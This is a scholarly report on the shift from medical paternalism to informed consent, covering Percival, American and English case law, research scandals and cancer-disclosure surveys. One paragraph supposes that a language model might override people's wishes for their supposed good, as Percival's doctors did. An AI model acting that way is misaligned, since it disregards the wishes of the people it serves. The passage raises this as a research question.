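# From medical paternalism to informed consent: what the change shows about how contingent norms of deference are

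## Deference, beneficence and what it means for a norm to be contingent

Informed consent requires a doctor to obtain a competent patient's free authorisation for a treatment, after the patient has learned and understood what matters to the choice. Medical ethicists now treat it as the core of their subject, but it is recent. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) dates the term to 1957 and serious discussion of the idea to about 1972. For most of the centuries before that, Western medical ethics left decisions to the doctor, who worked for the patient's benefit as he understood it and could hide a diagnosis if he thought the truth would do harm. Ethicists call this medical paternalism. The change raises the question of whether deferring to what others want is a stable human norm or one that certain societies adopted recently and might never have adopted.

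Thomas Percival, the English physician whose *Medical Ethics* appeared in 1803, held that when a truthful answer might kill the patient who asked for it, the patient's right to the truth lapsed and the doctor should deceive him. His friend Thomas Gisborne, a clergyman, thought a doctor must never make the danger sound smaller than he believes it to be. The American Medical Association sided with Percival in its 1847 code of ethics and copied many of his passages almost word for word. In 1981 the association's Judicial Council declared that patients should be able to make their own choices even where the doctor disagrees. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* (Shutzberg, 2021) cites surveys in which 90% of American doctors preferred not to disclose a cancer diagnosis fully in 1961, and 97% preferred to tell about twenty years later. It would be hard to argue that doctors cared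 less about their patients in 1847 or 1961 than in 1981, but they disagreed about what caring for a patient requires.

Honesty with patients is separate from deference to them, though, as the early advocates of honesty show. Benjamin Rush and John Gregory, two eighteenth-century physicians who wanted an educated public, hoped that patients who understood their doctor's advice would follow it. Rush told doctors to yield to patients on small matters but keep an "inflexible authority" where life was at stake. Worthington Hooker, a Connecticut physician, was almost alone in his profession when he attacked benevolent deception in 1849. He objected to what habitual lying would do to society and to medicine. According to Beauchamp and Faden, none of the three wanted the patient to decide. Rush's willingness to yield on small matters also suggests that the later change was more in how far deference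 extended than in whether it existed.

### Whose judgement counts

Deference means doing what another person wants because they want it, even when one thinks something else would be better for them. Beneficence means acting for another person's good. *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a doctor's idea of benefit and harm can differ sharply from the patient's, so beneficence here means acting for the patient's good as the helper judges it.

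Deference and beneficence usually lead to the same act. John Stuart Mill argued that adults usually know their own good better than others do and care about it more. A doctor who accepts this will follow her patients' wishes out of beneficence alone, until she is sure that a particular patient is wrong. Cases where everyone else is sure the patient is wrong therefore show the difference between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and will die without it. Concern for his health cannot explain why the doctor should accept his refusal.

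Paternalism is acting for a competent person's good against her wishes or without regard to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and whoever acts does so only because he believes it will make her better off or promote her interests. Withholding information that someone has a right to have is a clear case of interference. The encyclopedia's entry on beneficence uses a narrower definition, which requires the paternalist to override preferences he knows about. The difference matters for the history of cancer because a doctor who never asks his patient whether she wants to hear the diagnosis overrides no known preference but still acts without her consent. This report uses the broader definition, which includes such cases.

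A milder position, "soft" paternalism, is compatible with deference. In one of Mill's examples, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in his own language. The soft paternalist holds him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and lets him cross if he knows and still wants to.

Informed consent has five elements: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. The patient must be able to understand and decide. The doctor must disclose the material facts, meaning those a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives, and the patient must understand them. Nobody else may control the decision. The patient must also authorise the treatment, an element people tend to overlook. Beauchamp and Faden's second *Informed Consent* entry (1995) distinguishes authorising from complying. A patient who listens to a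 full explanation, says nothing and lets the nurse go ahead has complied with a plan, but she has not given permission knowing that it was hers to give. When a 1982 Harris poll asked American doctors what informed consent meant to them, only 26% mentioned permission or agreement, and in a related question only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought of it as explaining things. Hospitals often count any approval that satisfies their rules as consent, which in practice can mean a signature. Evidence that doctors disclose more or collect more signatures therefore does not show that they defer more to patients.

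Consent also gives patients the right to refuse treatment without giving them the right to demand it. A patient who may refuse a transplant cannot demand the next kidney ahead of others on the list. The right to refuse extends beyond the informed choices that the theory of consent is meant to protect. Someone who turns down a safe and useful operation because of a simple factual mistake has not made an informed choice, but doctors still may not operate on him by force.

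### One patient under four rules

In an invented case, a retired schoolteacher of sixty-four, fully competent, has pancreatic cancer. Chemotherapy might give her several more months but would make many of them miserable. Her doctor thinks the extra months are worth it. Her son and daughter agree, and fear the diagnosis would crush her. If she knew, she would rather go home without treatment.

Suppose the rule is that the doctor decides. He tells the patient that she has an inflammation that needs strong drugs, and he starts the course. Even if he is kind, and right about what the months would be worth to her, all three conditions for paternalism hold. A more scrupulous doctor might first ask her what she values. If he treats her answers as evidence about her good and keeps the decision for himself, he is still following the same rule.

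Suppose a patient's son and daughter decide for her. They choose chemotherapy and ask the doctor not to tell her the name of the disease. If he thinks this is a mistake but does it anyway, he is deferring to them, not to her. Defenders of this family-centred alternative to individual consent, often described as Confucian, make a serious argument that relatives know the patient well and that several people are less likely to err than one. But that argument is about who can best judge what is good for her, so it only replaces the doctor with the family as the beneficent judge, without anyone consulting her.

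If the patient gets to decide, the doctor tells her the diagnosis and what to expect with and without chemotherapy. He can argue with her, and perhaps he should. If she declines chemotherapy, he arranges care at home, though he still thinks she chose badly.

The remaining rule is that the patient chooses who decides. Before discussing the results, the doctor asks how much she wants to know and whom he should talk to. Suppose instead that the teacher tells him she would hate to make this choice and trusts her daughter. The daughter hears the diagnosis and chooses chemotherapy, and the mother never learns what the disease is called. Because she delegated the choice, the doctor who honours it defers to her as fully as the one who sends her home untreated, even though a visitor on the ward would see exactly what they would see if the family had decided without consulting her. If he had insisted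 on telling her everything, he would have overridden her wishes for the sake of her independence, which is itself a kind of paternalism.

Family involvement alone, then, shows little about whether doctors in a given country defer to patients. It also matters whether anyone asked the patient, and what happens if she changes her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes waivers that let the doctor withhold the details and decide for the patient until she asks to resume control. These are fairly easy to reconcile with her autonomy. Bioethicists are warier of waivers that give the doctor unlimited authority, and some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, may be impossible to waive.

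A harder case is the patient whom nobody asks, in a place where most patients would want their relatives to handle such things. A doctor who turns to the family there is guessing at her wishes. He may well guess right, but he can say only that she would probably consent, not that she has. He can rely on that guess as long as she gives no sign to the contrary. If she asks him outright what is wrong with her and he lies, he is not guided by her wishes. The delegation must also be voluntary, and it is hardly voluntary if a mother's children have made it plain to her that good mothers do not ask.

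### Fast, local or accidental

A contingent norm is one that could easily have been absent or different, given other events or circumstances. People who call a norm contingent often have evidence only that it changed fast or varies from place to place. Neither fact implies that the norm depended on accidents.

How quickly a norm collapses is a poor guide to how contingent it was. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defines norms as patterns of behaviour that are self-enforcing within a group, meaning that people want to conform when they expect everyone else to. He counts medical treatment among his examples. A practice of this kind can last even when many who follow it privately doubt it, then collapse within a few years once enough of them expect their colleagues to switch. An accident such as a scandal could trigger the collapse. The slow improvement of cancer treatment could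 trigger an equally quick one without any accident, once it reaches the point where patients need to know what they are being treated for.

Variation is similarly ambiguous. Two countries may have different norms because their histories diverged, or because one has the conditions that produce the norm and the other does not yet.

A norm can even be accidental without varying at all. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, discusses the philosopher Will MacAskill's claim that values are far more historically contingent than they look, with the abolition of slavery as the example. It summarises the historian Christopher Brown's account, in which many civilisations had people who questioned slavery, but lasting and successful advocacy against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect such advocacy to have begun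 more than once. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a single start is less surprising if abolition needed an economy that could run on wage labour and Britain developed one early.

Biologists have a cleaner way to pose the problem. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, separate chance from contingency in a narrow sense. To apply their distinction to societies, let P(N | s) be the probability that a society starting from conditions s ends up with norm N. Chance plays a role if, for a given s, this probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Contingency in the narrow sense plays a role if the probability differs between starting conditions. The norm is necessary if P(N | s) = 1 for every s. Telling these apart requires several runs from each of several starting points. Xie and colleagues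 took six proteins from one family, some modern and some reconstructed from the distant past, and evolved each four times in the laboratory towards a chosen binding behaviour. Every run reached the behaviour, but the routes hardly overlapped. Of 100 altered states that appeared in the protein sequences, 73 appeared in only one run.

Although proteins and societies differ, two lessons from the experiment apply to both. First, whether outcomes converge depends on how coarsely one describes them. Patients in every country might learn that they have cancer, while who then decides what to do differs from country to country. Second, history provides many starting points but only one run from each. Comparing these runs can show that an outcome was not necessary, but it cannot separate chance from the effect of different starting points. The runs are also not independent, since doctors train abroad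 and read foreign journals.

We still need to look at the pattern of change. If norms are contingent, in the sense that they depend on accidents, we should expect a different pattern than if they converge, meaning that separate societies move toward the same norm.

| | If the norm depends on accidents | If societies are converging |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Change spreads outward from wherever the accident happened, along ties of language, law and training, or follows no order | Societies change as they reach some shared condition, such as effective treatment, even where they have little contact |
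| Direction | Some societies move towards deference and others away from it, and similar societies stay apart | Societies with different starting points move the same way |
| Reversibility | A new court, government or scandal can undo the change, and nothing in particular restores it | Reversals are rare and brief, or follow the loss of the condition behind the change |

Neither convergence across societies nor persistence over time is decisive alone. Societies can all move in the same direction by copying a single accident, although a society's keeping what it copied when it was free to drop it is some evidence against accident. Persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a self-enforcing norm is hard to dislodge however it arose. A clear reversal would be more informative. Convergence, if it is real, would not show that deference is part of human nature. People might reliably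 arrive at it under modern conditions, which would make it recent but not accidental.

The degree to which deference is contingent matters for AI because language models learn by predicting human text. A model that came to care about people might do what they want, or it might do what it judged good for them, as Percival would have done with his patients. Its training text contains both approaches, including medical codes that instructed doctors to deceive patients and codes that instruct them to ask for consent. Researchers dispute whether a powerful AI would respect the preferences of weaker agents at all. If such respect is common throughout human conduct, a model could learn it from almost any large sample of writing. If it developed recently in a few countries, more depends on the choice of training texts and on how developers train the model afterwards. Medicine may provide an early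 test, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that a language model predicts they would later be glad to have had.

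## How American and English courts made consent a duty

### Permission to operate

Doctors in the English-speaking world needed a patient's permission to operate long before anyone spoke of informed consent. Capron (2018), in *Where Did Informed Consent for Research Come From?*, finds the requirement in the laws that the Duke of York gave New York in 1665, which followed English common law. In *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), an English court heard the case of a man whose broken leg had begun to heal. A surgeon and an apothecary broke it again, without asking him, to try out a steel device for straightening it. Other surgeons testified that nobody in their profession should do this without the patient's consent, and he won. The judges took this rule from surgeons' own custom. They thought it reasonable to tell a patient what was about to happen so that he could summon his courage, a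 reason that had little to do with letting him choose.

American judges found a different basis for the rule in the early twentieth century. Anna Mohr had agreed to surgery on her right ear, but once she was unconscious her surgeon decided that the left one needed it more and operated on that instead. In *Mohr v Williams* (1905) the Minnesota Supreme Court called this assault and battery, even though nobody had shown that he operated badly. In *Pratt v Davis*, an Illinois case of the same year, a surgeon had removed a woman's uterus and ovaries to treat her epilepsy. He testified that he had deliberately deceived her, and argued that a patient who puts herself in a surgeon's care consents to whatever he thinks best. The court answered that a free citizen's first right is "his right to himself".

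The most famous of these cases is *Schloendorff v Society of New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff had agreed to an examination under ether but had refused an operation. The surgeon removed a tumour anyway. She then developed gangrene and lost several fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body". But Schloendorff lost her case because she had sued the hospital, and the court held that it was not liable for its surgeons' actions.

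To explain why these disputes reached the courts when they did, Szczygiel (1994), in *Beyond Informed Consent*, points to anaesthesia and the growth of hospitals. A New Jersey court explained in 1912 that patients had once been awake during operations, so the surgeon could always ask them. Anaesthesia let surgeons change the plan while patients could not object, and hospital rules kept patients' families out of the room. As Bazzano, Durant and Brantley (2021) point out in *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information*, the plaintiffs in the leading cases were all women, at a time when most American women could not vote.

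The wrong in all these cases was battery, which is touching someone deliberately without permission. Whether the operation succeeded makes no difference to a claim of battery. But to get permission, the doctor only has to say what he is going to do and have the patient agree. Mohr's surgeon would not have committed battery if she had agreed to let him operate on whichever ear looked worse, even if he had never mentioned that she might lose some hearing. A right to be informed also requires the doctor to volunteer the risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing, to a patient who may not know to ask about them.

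### Whether doctors used to ask

Historians disagree about how much of this was new to doctors. Jay Katz (1995), in *Legal and Ethical Issues of Consent in Healthcare*, argued that disclosure and consent, beyond the most rudimentary kind, were "alien to medical practice". Katz, a psychiatrist and lawyer, found no authoritative statement from the profession that encouraged either in ordinary treatment. In his view, judges created informed consent, wrongly assuming that a doctor who kept quiet had departed from normal practice. He also doubted the usual excuse that patients were too ignorant or frightened to decide. Talking openly would have required doctors to admit how uncertain they were, and he suspected that many preferred not to admit it even to themselves.

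The historian Martin Pernick found a livelier tradition in nineteenth-century America, where almost anyone could practise medicine. Homeopaths, osteopaths and sellers of patent medicines competed with regular doctors, and a paying patient who disliked one doctor's advice could go to another. Szczygiel, who sets out Pernick's case, adds a New York surgeon's recollection that American doctors of the 1870s had to put up with "too much quizzing" and waste time arguing patients into agreement. He thought their European colleagues had more authority. Treatment usually took place in the patient's home, with relatives watching. But Pernick's work on anaesthesia also contains evidence that surgeons sometimes used it to subdue patients who objected, and did this to women far more often than to men.

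Beauchamp and Faden accept that surgeons were asking permission by the mid-nineteenth century, but deny that this met their strict definition of informed consent, since it had little to do with the patient's right to decide. Surgeons asked because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and because it is physically difficult to operate on someone who has not agreed.

The age of the norm depends on which of these practices is meant. The rule against operating on people who refuse dates back to at least 1665, but the rule that patients decide after being told what matters to the decision hardly existed before 1957. Doctors could have deferred to patients without the second rule, since a doctor can do what a patient wants without telling her much. But a doctor who gives in because he needs the fee is not deferring in the sense used here.

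Pernick's account still matters because it makes the history look less like a single step from paternalism to consent. By 1901 every state required doctors to hold a licence, and the American Medical Association was gaining control of medical schools. Patients had fewer places to go for treatment, and medicine was becoming harder for them to follow. According to Szczygiel, their part in decisions shrank as a result. If that is right, a paying patient in 1850 may have had more say than her granddaughter in 1930, and the later reform partly restored influence that patients had lost through the profession's success. Patients' influence would then have depended on how much power doctors had over them, and could have fallen as well as risen.

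### Salgo, Natanson and Canterbury

Martin Salgo was fifty-five when doctors at Stanford injected dye into his aorta to look for a blockage. He woke the next morning unable to move his legs, and never recovered their use. A jury awarded him $250,000. In 1957 a California appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on a point other than consent. In its guidance for the retrial, the court wrote that a doctor is liable if he withholds facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent". It added that he may use some discretion in describing the risks, as long as this is consistent with "full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent".

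It is hard to see how a doctor could follow both halves of that instruction. Capron reports that the court had copied the paragraph word for word, without saying so, from a brief by the American College of Surgeons. This seems to conflict with Katz's claim that doctors had no thinking of their own to offer the judges, though the surgeons may have cared mainly about the part on discretion. Doctors later resented the term "informed consent" as a lawyers' invention, but it had come from a surgeons' organisation. The doctrine's wording, at least, was partly accidental.

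Three years later the Kansas Supreme Court heard the case of Irma Natanson, who suffered bad burns from radiation treatment for breast cancer. Her doctor had not warned her of the danger. In *Natanson v Kline* (1960) the court held that a doctor must explain, in language as simple as necessary, the illness, the proposed treatment, the chances of success, the alternatives and "perhaps" the risks. It reasoned that each person is master of his own body and may refuse even life-saving surgery.

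But the court treated the doctor's silence as negligence (a failure to take proper care) rather than battery. It measured proper care by what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed in the same circumstances. Katz thought this undid most of what the court had just promised. Doctors could legally say little if most other doctors did the same. A patient usually needed another doctor to testify that the first had said too little, and she could recover damages only if she had suffered physical injury and would have refused the treatment if she had known. He also thought negligence was the wrong category, because doctors who kept quiet about risks generally did so on purpose.

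The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, broke with this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. In 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him that he needed an operation on his spine. His mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, and Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, where staff had left him unattended, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because they might refuse surgery they needed or become so distressed that it went badly.

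Canterbury had offered no evidence that doctors customarily mention such a risk, which would normally have ended his claim about disclosure under the test of the reasonable doctor. The court rejected that test. It doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and suspected that medical witnesses merely reported what they would have done themselves. It also held that whether a risk is worth running is often not a medical question. If doctors decide how much a patient hears, they can in practice decide for her. A doctor must therefore disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding. Both the likelihood and the severity of the harm matter, so even a very small chance of paralysis may count. A doctor need not mention dangers everyone knows about, such as infection.

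The new test was what a *reasonable* patient would want to know, since the judges thought it unfair to make doctors guess at each patient's peculiarities. Similarly, to prove causation, a patient who sued had to show that a prudent person in her position would have declined the treatment, and her own word was not enough. The judges worried, sensibly, that injured people will sincerely misremember what they would have chosen. But Katz objected that the right at stake may be the right to be unreasonable. The rule seriously limited the court's deference to patients, because someone who would have refused for reasons that most people find foolish wins nothing, even though her doctor kept the choice from her.

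Canterbury gained little from the decision, because the jury at his second trial found against him, according to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses. His case and Schloendorff's both support Capron's remark that judges have long been more willing to make grand statements about patients' rights than to hold doctors responsible. Even so, the high courts of California and Rhode Island also adopted tests based on the patient's needs in 1972. LSU Law Center's *Changing Values* gives much of the credit to legal scholars, who built a theory of consent from a small number of lawsuits, nearly all of which also involved other bad care.

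### Experiments and the Belmont Report

A separate set of rules grew out of medical research. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of deadly experiments on concentration-camp prisoners, and laid down principles for research on human beings, known as the Nuremberg Code. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". An American expert had wrongly told the judges that civilised countries already observed it. Capron thinks American researchers largely ignored the Code for twenty-five years because it bore no relation to what they did. They also regarded it as a code for Nazis. When the US Army began writing similar terms into its research contracts, Harvard Medical School persuaded it in 1961 to accept Harvard's own standards.

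Germany already had consent rules. Prussia introduced them in 1900, after a public outcry over doctors who had infected poor people and orphans with venereal diseases. The Weimar government added more in response to new abuses, and the Nazis never repealed them. The rules evidently did not protect prisoners whom the state had handed over to the experimenters.

The American scandals came to light gradually. In 1963 researchers injected live cancer cells into twenty-two patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn without telling them what the injections contained. In 1966 Henry Beecher, the Harvard anaesthetist who had drafted his school's standards for the Army, published a list of unethical experiments by respected researchers. The most notorious case is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had been observing untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama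 since the 1930s. Its staff told the men they were receiving free treatment for "bad blood". Thirteen articles in medical journals reported on the study, but Beauchamp and Faden note that it met no serious challenge until the press exposed it in 1972.

Congress set up a national commission in 1974, which published the Belmont Report at the end of the decade. The report placed consent under respect for persons, which it distinguished from beneficence. Earlier federal policies had implied that consent was meant to protect people from risk. The commission held that consent protects their autonomy and dignity, so a subject's consent matters even when an experiment is safe and good for her. Beauchamp and Faden call this the first explicit philosophical position on informed consent in a government-sponsored document.

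Tuskegee cannot have caused the change in the law on treatment, because the D.C. Circuit decided *Canterbury* in May 1972 and the newspapers broke the Tuskegee story in July. Beauchamp and Faden suggest a common cause: the civil rights, women's and consumer movements, and campaigns for prisoners and the mentally ill, had made Americans think about medicine in terms of rights. The American Medical Association's 1981 statement on consent then closely followed the wording of *Canterbury*. On this account, different scandals would probably have changed the timing more than the outcome. The outcome was still not inevitable, since the movements might have failed.

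### England keeps the doctor's test

English judges inherited the same law of battery, but in 1957, the year of *Salgo*, an English court let the medical profession set the standard for what doctors must tell patients. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or warned him of the risk. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. This test covered both treatment and what doctors told patients. The jury found for the hospital.

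In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, first considered whether patients have a right to know the risks of treatment. Amy Sidaway had been seriously injured in an operation, and said she would have refused it if her surgeon had warned her. She lost, but the judges disagreed about why. Lord Diplock applied *Bolam* without reservation. He thought that mentioning risks unasked could only put patients off treatment that was good for them. But he accepted that a judge, as a highly educated man, would want to know all the risks and decide for himself, and that a doctor would no doubt answer such a man's questions. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide and proposed a test close to the American one. Lord Bridge saw the logic of the American doctrine but found it impractical. He left disclosure mainly to doctors,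 but allowed judges to step in where the need for a warning was obvious, as with a 10% risk of stroke.

The law changed with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. In diabetic mothers the risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth is 9–10%. Her obstetrician knew this, and knew she was anxious about the baby's size, but did not tell her of the risk. Serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and the doctor believed that any diabetic woman who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did stick. He went twelve minutes with little or no oxygen and was born with cerebral palsy.

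The Scottish courts, following *Sidaway*, had ruled against Montgomery, partly because she had expressed worries without asking about specific risks. The Supreme Court found this perverse, since the patients who know least are the least able to ask. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The second part came from an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye had not been told of a risk to the other. It defers more to the individual patient than *Canterbury* did. The British judges also asked what Montgomery herself would have chosen, and concluded that she would probably have had the caesarean. A patient who makes it clear that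 she does not want to discuss the risks may decline to hear them, so patients can still leave the choice to their doctors.

*Montgomery* left doctors in control of which treatments they offer. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who had chest pains, because in her professional judgement they were not appropriate for him. He later died, and his family sued. The court held unanimously that the *Bolam* test determines which alternatives are reasonable. Doctors still cannot limit the discussion to the option they prefer, as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains. But they need not mention a treatment that a responsible body of doctors would agree is unsuitable.

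The forty-three years between *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* overstate how long English patients waited. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, was already telling them in 1998 to disclose much of what the Supreme Court later required, and the English Court of Appeal adopted a patient's test in 1999. Still, two countries with the same legal tradition and similar medicine differed for about a quarter of a century. Chance probably affected the timing, since the five judges in *Sidaway* gave several lines of reasoning, and a different panel might well have adopted Lord Scarman's test in 1985.

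The direction of the change looks less accidental. The highest courts of Canada (1980), Australia (1992) and the United Kingdom all moved from the doctor's test towards the patient's. These are not three independent cases, because the judges were reading one another's judgments, and an American innovation spreading through a shared language and legal system would produce the same pattern. But copying alone does not explain why British judges examined the American rule in 1985, mostly rejected it, and accepted something stronger thirty years later. The UK Supreme Court gave its own reasons: patients had come to see themselves as holders of rights and as consumers, they could look up their illnesses on the internet, and human rights law had made judges more conscious of self-determination. Judges may cite such changes to justify a decision they already wanted to reach. Still, the doctors' regulator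 had moved before the judges did, which suggests that the pressure did not come only from the courts.

### What remains of the doctor's rule

Comparing American states with one another gives stronger evidence for accident than comparing America with England, because the states are more alike. *Canterbury* alarmed doctors, and medical societies turned to state legislatures, which were already dealing with a crisis in malpractice insurance. Almost half the states passed laws on informed consent between 1975 and 1977. Where a state's courts had not yet clearly chosen a test, every legislature that addressed the question chose the doctor's. Some legislatures also overrode courts that had chosen the patient's test. Szczygiel found the states almost evenly split between the two tests in 1994. *What Does the Evolution From Informed Consent to Shared Decision Making Teach* (Childress and Childress,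 2020) reports that many jurisdictions still use the doctor's test.

Whether a patient has a legal right to be told about a 1% risk can depend on whether her state's judges or its legislators reached the question first, and on how well the local medical society lobbied. The laws of the 1970s also show that an organised profession can reverse a move towards deference. The states did come to agree that doctors must disclose something about risks, with Georgia the last to do so, in 1988.

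Both tests keep therapeutic privilege, which permits a doctor to withhold information that would itself harm the patient. It is Percival's argument for deception reduced to an exception that permits silence but not lies. The danger is that any doctor who thinks a patient will choose badly can say that the truth would harm her. The D.C. Circuit and the British judges in *Montgomery* therefore ruled that a doctor may not stay silent merely to prevent a patient from refusing treatment the doctor thinks she needs. The D.C. Circuit's decision, the one best known for patients' rights, still kept a small role for the family. When a patient cannot safely hear the risks, the doctor may have to tell a close relative and seek the relative's consent. Capron thinks doctors could still easily use the privilege to avoid the duty to disclose altogether.

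Practice is harder to measure than law. In one study from the late 1960s, half the doctors surveyed thought it medically proper to remove a woman's breast with no authorisation except the general consent form she had signed on entering hospital, and 30% thought it ethically proper. By 1982 almost all American doctors said they obtained written consent before surgery on hospital patients, and at least 85% said they usually obtained some form of consent for minor operations and for setting fractures. This is a large change, at least in what doctors said they did. Beauchamp and Faden nevertheless doubt that it reflected much respect for patients' authority. They quote researchers who watched doctors and patients together and concluded that the doctor still in effect made the decision.

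Signed forms are especially weak evidence. Bazzano and colleagues report that research consent forms often run to more than twenty pages and require more education than many readers have. The forms have grown longer and more complex, perhaps because listing every risk protects the institution better than it informs the patient. The judges in *Montgomery* warned that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information, let alone by routinely demanding a signature.

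Shared decision making is the main attempt to do better. A US presidential commission proposed it in 1982, drawing on Katz's work, and described valid consent as a process of mutual respect and participation. In the narrower versions, the doctor provides evidence about each option and the patient states her preferences. Childress and Childress object that this assumes people arrive with settled preferences, when many work out what they want only by talking it over. In the broader versions, the doctor also asks probing questions and makes recommendations, which helps an undecided patient but makes it easier for a paternalistic doctor to steer her.

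The word "shared" is also a problem, because if doctor and patient still disagree after a long, friendly conversation, both law and ethics give the patient the right to decide. Some proponents concede that "assisted decision making" would be more accurate. Practical obstacles include the time such conversations take and many patients' fear that a doctor who finds them difficult will give them worse care. A patient with that fear may agree to a plan she would have turned down if she had felt free to argue.

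## American doctors and the cancer diagnosis, 1961 to 1979

The court cases were mostly about the risks of treatment. American doctors decided among themselves whether to tell patients their diagnosis. Sisk, Frankel and colleagues write in *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine* that for most of the country's history doctors thought it acceptable to withhold it. They appear to have reversed their policy on cancer in less than twenty years.

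### The case for concealment

Telling the family before the patient was respectable advice in England in 1803, when Percival published *Medical Ethics*. He advised doctors not to be quick with gloomy predictions, because bad news could do harm and because dwelling on the danger made a doctor's services look more important, which he thought was how quacks behaved. When the danger was real, the doctor should warn the patient's friends in good time, but tell the patient only "if absolutely necessary". Even then he should leave the task to someone else if he could, because the news was most frightening when it came from a doctor.

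In a long note, Percival set out the dispute about lying to the sick. Gisborne, who objected to such lies, wrote that a doctor may say little, provided it is true. Samuel Johnson hated this kind of lie more than any other because he believed that people had often told it to him. He added that nobody can be sure how the truth will affect a patient, and that the shock might even cure him. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson disagreed, arguing that patients will not later reproach a doctor who cheered them up with false hopes. He was in effect guessing that patients would consent to being deceived, and those who died could not tell anyone if he was wrong.

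Percival divided the duty of truthfulness in two. He thought the doctor owed the first part to the listener as a matter of justice, but that this duty lapsed when an honest answer might kill the patient. His example was a patient who was the father of a large family. The second part concerned the doctor's own integrity, which a generous doctor would sacrifice for his patient. Percival admired Arria, a Roman whose son died while her husband was dangerously ill. She held the funeral in secret, told her husband that the boy had slept well, and left the room whenever she could not hold back her tears. But Percival thought that cases calling for such lies were rare, and he warned doctors that the habit of lying could damage their love of truth.

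The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* of 1847 adopted the rule about gloomy predictions. Its articles on doctors and patients left out Percival's warning and added a medical reason for the rule, that a doctor's words or manner can shorten a life, just as his acts can. Avoiding anything that might discourage the patient was therefore "a sacred duty". Patients also had a duty to obey their doctor's prescriptions promptly and without question, and never to let their own "crude opinions" about the treatment influence them.

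If hearing a diagnosis can kill a patient, a doctor who conceals it is only following the ordinary duty not to injure people. In 1883 the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth his doctor knows than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit (2023), in *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World*, quote him alongside Hippocrates, who also advised doctors to conceal most things, because patients had got worse after hearing a prognosis. These arguments all depend on the empirical claim that bad news harms sick people, for which their supporters offered only anecdotes.

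Doctors were still giving similar advice in the middle of the twentieth century. The encyclopedia article *Cancer, Ethical Issues Related to Diagnosis and Treatment* recounts that in 1946 Charles Lund recommended calling a cancer a cyst or a lesion and giving the patient only a rough idea of the treatment. Harold Sage, a surgeon at Bellevue Hospital in New York, asked "Is the truth a necessity?" in a 1950s radio series for doctors. He thought the answer depended on the patient's personality, education, beliefs, age and faith, according to WNYC's *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family*.

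### Two surveys, sixteen years apart

By then concealment had begun to interfere with treatment. Doctors had a better chance of treating cancers they caught early, so health educators printed pamphlets about the warning signs. Some doctors complained that the pamphlets were spreading "mass cancerophobia", while others thought ignorance only helped the disease (Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, *Communication*). Researchers began asking doctors what they told patients, and asking patients what they wanted to hear. The table combines the surveys Tomori and colleagues describe with others from Aljubran (2010), *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*.

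| Year | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1948, 1955, 1962 | American adults | 63%, 64% and 60% thought a doctor should tell a person who has cancer |
| 1950 | 100 cancer patients and 100 other patients | 89% and 82% would prefer to know |
| 1953 | About 440 Philadelphia doctors | 31% said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis |
| 1957 | Patients at a Wisconsin tumour clinic, and their families | 87% of those who answered thought patients should know |
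| 1960 | 5,000 doctors | 16% said they always told |
| 1961 | 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital, Chicago | 90% preferred not to tell |
| 1977 | 264 doctors at a university hospital | 97% preferred to tell |

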